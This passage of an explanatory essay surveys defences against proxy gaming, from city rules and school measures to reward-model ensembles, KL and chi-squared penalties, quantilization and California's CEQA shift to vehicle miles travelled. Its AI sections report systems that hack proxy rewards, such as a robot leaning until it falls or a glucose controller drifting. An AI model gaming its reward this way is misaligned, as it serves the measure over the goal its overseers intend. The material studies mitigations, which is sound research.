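Suppose a city wants lively squares and proposes that at least 200 people must enter a square between noon and one o'clock. The easiest way to pass is to move a bus stop so that commuters have to cut across the square. If 200 commuters each take a minute to cross, the square passes with 200 person-minutes of use, while a small square where 60 people spend the whole hour over lunch fails with 3,600. Requiring 1,000 person-minutes instead would reverse both results. The city should then check the new rule for loopholes too, because 50 people who each wait 20 minutes for a late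 bus would satisfy it.

Pre-gaming takes little effort, but the writer will not think of everything, and the people subject to the rule will have more time to study it and more to gain. Closing every loophole also has drawbacks. Manheim describes a school that measures teachers' hours in the classroom and so discourages lesson planning. If it also required fixed hours of planning, teachers could no longer decide how best to prepare. Manheim cites related research on planning but no trial of pre-gaming itself.

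### Using several measures, and keeping one apart

If a government judges schools half on reading and half on arithmetic, art and science count for nothing. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of a neglected subject, such as hours of art classes, would reduce the pressure to cancel it. Several measures are also harder to game than one if they require different behaviour.

AI developers can do something similar with an ensemble of reward models, for example by giving each answer the lowest score from any model. Suppose three models give a padded answer 9, 8 and 3, and a plain answer 7, 7 and 6. The padded answer wins on the first model's score and ties on the average, but the plain answer wins on the lowest score, 6 to 3. Neth cites a 2023 paper in which Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles help against over-optimisation. However, the developer has to train and run several models,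 and one model's mistake can give a good answer a low score. Models that learned from the same comparisons may also all overrate padding. Neth makes the general point that a whole set of proxies can still miss something nobody can measure.

Another option is to keep one measure out of the incentive, so that nobody gains by distorting it. Patient surveys provided this kind of check on the four-hour target in England. Similarly, a company that pays its staff for sales could track how many customers come back, since Manheim notes that overzealous selling tends to reduce repeat sales. The company has to pay for data that it can't use to set bonuses, and managers will be tempted to use it anyway, at which point they need a new check.

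Random audits show whether people are reporting the number honestly. Inspectors who go only where people complain, as New York's did, find faults but can't tell how common they are. If auditors draw 50 results at random from several thousand and find five false ones, they can estimate that about 10% of all the results are false, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. Audits also deter cheating if the fines are high enough. They don't help when a number is reported accurately but measures the wrong thing, like the weight of the Soviet factory's gigantic nail.

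### Stopping when things get worse

Neth describes a strategy he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and increase it until the goal starts to get worse. Then they stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. They don't have to measure the goal exactly, but they must be able to tell whether it is getting better or worse. Karwowski and colleagues, whom Neth cites, suggest a similar form of early stopping for reinforcement learning.

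The whole gain can be lost if the warning comes too late. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, a world that started with 3 of each would already be back to its original total if people noticed the decline only after beauty had fallen to 2.

The strategy does not guarantee any gain, because the goal may fall from the first step. Neth also doubts that people can always read the signal. Nobody may be able to tell whether a complex goal is rising or falling, or the damage may appear years later. The goal may also fall for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster, and people might then abandon a policy that was helping. He still finds the strategy plausible for public policy, and for AI as long as people can switch the system off. The obvious source for the signal is a measure that is not part of the incentive. Gao and colleagues could see where their gold score peaked, but a developer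 without a gold model would have to pay for fresh human judgements.

### Staying close to known behaviour

People usually choose a proxy because it matched the goal in behaviour they had already seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls that behaviour the base policy and uses *r* for the correlation between proxy and goal under it. It defines reward hacking as optimisation that achieves less of the goal than the base policy did. Its remedy is to subtract from the proxy score a penalty that grows as the system departs from the base policy.

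To see why this works, split the proxy into a part that follows the goal and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The further the system departs from ordinary behaviour, the more of a rise in the proxy could come from the remainder alone. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in goal ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

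Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures the departure from ordinary behaviour. It is the average, over the system's new behaviour, of how many times likelier each action has become, minus 1. If a system picks only from the half of ordinary actions with the highest proxy scores, each of those actions becomes twice as likely, so χ² is 1. If it picks only from the top tenth, each becomes ten times as likely, so χ² is 9.

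Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy follows a normal distribution. The top half of actions averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, so the goal improves by at least (0.80 − 0.60)/0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. The top tenth averages 1.75 above the mean, but the amount subtracted rises from 0.60 to 1.80, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. The actual result could be much better. If goal and proxy were jointly normal, choosing from the top tenth would raise the goal by 1.4 standard deviations.

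Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties on five simulated tasks. The usual penalty in chatbot training uses the KL divergence to compare the system's actions with the base policy's. Their penalty uses the χ² divergence instead and also compares the situations the system ends up in. The table gives the score on the true goal, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on the goal |
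|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The glucose task shows why situations matter. Its proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. If a system gives slightly less insulin each time, each dose looks almost normal on its own, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range.

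Without a penalty, optimizing the proxy gave worse results than the base policy in all five tasks. With the χ² penalty, it achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The figures for every penalty are optimistic because they use the strength that worked best, which a developer who can't see the true goal would have to guess. The χ² penalty is also harder to compute because it requires training a second network to estimate the divergence. Any such penalty also discourages good untried ideas as well as bad ones.

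### Choosing at random among the better actions

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), limits pressure in a different way. A quantilizer takes a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might perform, ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

The attraction is a limit on harm that requires no knowledge of what the harm is. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under ordinary behaviour, and *h*(*a*) the harm it does that the proxy ignores, which is zero or more. The expected harm of ordinary behaviour, *H*, is the sum of *D*(*a*) × *h*(*a*) over all actions. The quantilizer keeps only the top-ranked actions, whose ordinary probabilities add up to *q*. To make them add up to 1, it divides each by *q*. Its expected harm is therefore

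sum over kept actions of (*D*(*a*)/*q*) × *h*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × (sum over kept actions of *D*(*a*) × *h*(*a*)) ≤ *H*/*q*

The last step holds because the kept actions can't do more harm in total than all the actions together.

With *q* = 0.1, expected harm is at most ten times the ordinary level. Suppose one in every 1,000 ordinary ways of running a factory shift causes £50,000 of damage, for an average of £50 a shift. In the worst case, all the damaging ways are in the top tenth by proxy score. The quantilizer then picks one of them in 1 shift out of 100, at an average cost of £500 a shift. A system that always chose the highest-scoring way might cause £50,000 of damage every shift. Lowering *q* to 0.01 raises the quantilizer's limit to £5,000 a shift. If scores are normally distributed, the average proxy score rises only from 1.75 to 2.67 standard deviations above the ordinary level.

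The bound is useful only if ordinary behaviour seldom does serious harm. Repetition also weakens it, and MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes three successive steps separately with *q* = 0.1, some sequences of steps can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times more likely than under ordinary behaviour. The bound also doesn't protect benefits that the proxy ignores. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if those benefits have no upper limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee, whereas imitation of people still has one.

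Carey also tried the method on three simple games with faulty scores. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and a system trained on the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better on the true goal than the fully optimised system in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. A shortage of examples may partly explain the pinball result, since Carey had 380 recorded games and the top 1% of them is about four.

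A forum post, *when to use quantilization*, sets out the conditions a real task would have to meet for quantilization to suit it. A result modestly better than a person's must be good enough, and the proxy and the human examples together must convey everything important. The post leaves open whether any important task meets those conditions.

### Changing the measure as it fails

All these methods keep the proxy and limit its use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead proposed changing it repeatedly. At each stage, the designer works out how much the goal would gain from giving each feature slightly more resources. The new proxy includes only the features with the largest and smallest gains. The system must hold everything else constant while it moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most.

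Their content recommender shows how well this can work. It has four amounts whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose it starts with 8 units of revenue, 4 of engagement quality, 4 of diversity and 2 of well-being, for a total of 18. Extra resources would raise well-being the most and revenue the least, so the first proxy is the sum of those two. Maximising it brings both to 5.83 and the total to 19.66. Each of the next two proxies is the sum of an amount at 5.83 and an amount at 4, and maximising it brings both to 5. The total is then 20, the highest possible.

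Neth objects that the method requires the measurements whose absence made a proxy necessary. To choose the first pair, the designers had to know how much well-being there was and what more of it was worth, and then hold diversity constant, which they could hardly do without measuring it. If they could do all this, they could have pursued the goal directly. This is a convincing objection to the method as a general solution. Neth still accepts the broader point that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent failure. People can often see which way a measure fails without being able to measure everything, as New York's planners did when they found spikes on ledges.

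### California's change from delay to distance

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires cities and counties to examine whether a proposed project would significantly harm the environment. For decades they judged a project's effect on transport by "level of service", a grade for driver delay that runs from A (free-flowing traffic) to F.

This measure favoured building where roads were empty. Suppose a developer could put 200 homes downtown, where each resident would drive 12 miles a day, or at the edge of the region, where each would drive 28. A few dozen extra cars at a crowded downtown junction could cause enough delay for the project to fail, while the same number at the edge would delay nobody. A developer whose project failed could add turning lanes or widen the road, which made the area worse for walking and encouraged more driving. The Governor's Office of Land Use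 and Climate Innovation describes these effects in its *SB 743 Frequently Asked Questions*.

A 2013 law, SB 743, required the state to find a measure that would promote lower greenhouse gas emissions, a wider choice of transport and a mix of land uses. The state chose vehicle miles travelled (VMT), the amount of driving a project generates. San Francisco switched in March 2016, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Background on CEQA Transportation Analysis*, and the rest of the state had to follow by July 2020.

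For homes and offices, the Governor's Office of Planning and Research's *Technical Advisory on Evaluating Transportation Impacts in CEQA* (2018) suggests setting the measure's threshold at 15% below the existing average per resident or per employee. According to *Thresholds Evaluation* (2019), by the transport consultancy Fehr & Peers, the planning office based this figure on published research and a state estimate of how much driving had to fall to meet climate goals. If the regional average is 20 miles a day, the threshold is 17, so the downtown homes now pass and the ones at the edge fail. Local agencies may choose a different threshold if they have evidence for it. They may also approve a project that fails, but they must look for feasible ways to reduce the harm.

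A per-person threshold does not limit total driving. Suppose a region of 100,000 people who average 20 miles a day gains 10,000 residents, all in new homes that just meet the 17-mile threshold, which is 15% below that average. Average driving falls by 1.4%, but total driving rises by 8.5%. Fehr & Peers' *SB743 VMT FAQ* (2020) points to evidence that a 15% reduction may not be enough for the state's climate goals, and warns that projects in places with little public transport will miss the threshold whatever their developers do.

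The best evidence on what followed is limited to local rules and procedures. Volker, Hosseinzade and Handy (2023), in *SB 743 Implementation by Local Governments for Land Use Projects*, gathered information from 274 of California's 539 cities and counties. All of them acknowledged the change, and most of the 181 with specific thresholds set them close to 15% for homes and offices. Less strict thresholds were more common where people already drove more. Only 38% mentioned any requirement to monitor whether developers' measures to reduce driving worked, and only 18 places gave real guidance on how to do it. Every jurisdiction with available information still used level of service outside environmental review, so the old measure kept some influence, although level-of-service studies could be cheaper than before.

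This doesn't show whether people drive less. *SB 743 at 10*, from Caltrans, the state transport department, quotes a 2022 state plan in which California admitted it was "not on track" to reduce driving as intended. That is weak evidence against the new measure, because it had been compulsory for only two years and applies only to new projects.

Other critics object to what the measure leaves out. In *Winners and Losers in California's VMT-Based CEQA System*, Noonan (2026), an environmental planner, points out that agencies need not count heavy trucks, which is odd if the goal is to reduce emissions. Projects within half a mile of frequent public transport generally pass without anyone estimating whether residents will use it. Noonan also objects that a shopping project in the city of Corona, expected to generate 3,377 vehicle trips a day, was not analysed because it would serve local people.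 The trip count alone doesn't show a problem, because a new supermarket mostly diverts shoppers from other shops. If each trip replaced one that was a mile longer, total driving would fall by 3,377 miles a day.

A mile in an electric car counts the same as a mile in a petrol car. If the goal were only to cut exhaust emissions, miles driven would become a worse proxy every year as more cars became electric. Caltrans replies that all driving also causes crashes, noise, and dust from tyres and brakes. That is a good reason to keep counting miles, but it does not support a threshold that the state derived from climate goals.

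In 2026 the measure was still in force, but its scope was in dispute. AB 2059, a bill before the state Assembly that spring, would presume that most transport projects in 22 largely rural counties have no significant effect on driving. Its sponsor calls this a narrow correction for places where the rules fit badly. Road widening would need a safety or evacuation purpose, but Noonan (2026), in *Op/Ed*, expects that almost any project could show one.

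Under a 2025 state law, an agency can also let a developer pay for a project's excess driving by contributing to a fund for affordable housing in places where people drive less. The price depends on the project's excess miles and the estimated cost of avoiding one mile in that region, as Murray (2026) explains in *Governor's Office Of Land Use And Climate Innovation Releases Draft Guidance*. The final rules came out on 30 June, and National Law Review's *Final Guidance Issued for AB 130 Statewide VMT Mitigation Program* (2026) notes that only projects with public funding can use the scheme at first.

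The credits assume that households in affordable housing drive less than households in comparable market-rate homes. Suppose the figures are 20 and 30 miles a day. A project that exceeds its threshold by 1,000 miles a day could then offset the excess by funding 100 affordable homes. Noonan objects in Streetsblog California's *Op/Ed* (2026) that affordable homes do not replace market-rate ones, so they bring extra households and extra driving, which here would be 2,000 miles a day. That figure is too high if the tenants already live in the region, because they already drive there. If they used to drive 35 miles a day, the new homes reduce driving by 1,500 miles a day, but if they used to drive 15, the homes add 500. Somebody would have to survey the tenants before and after they move to find out which is true.
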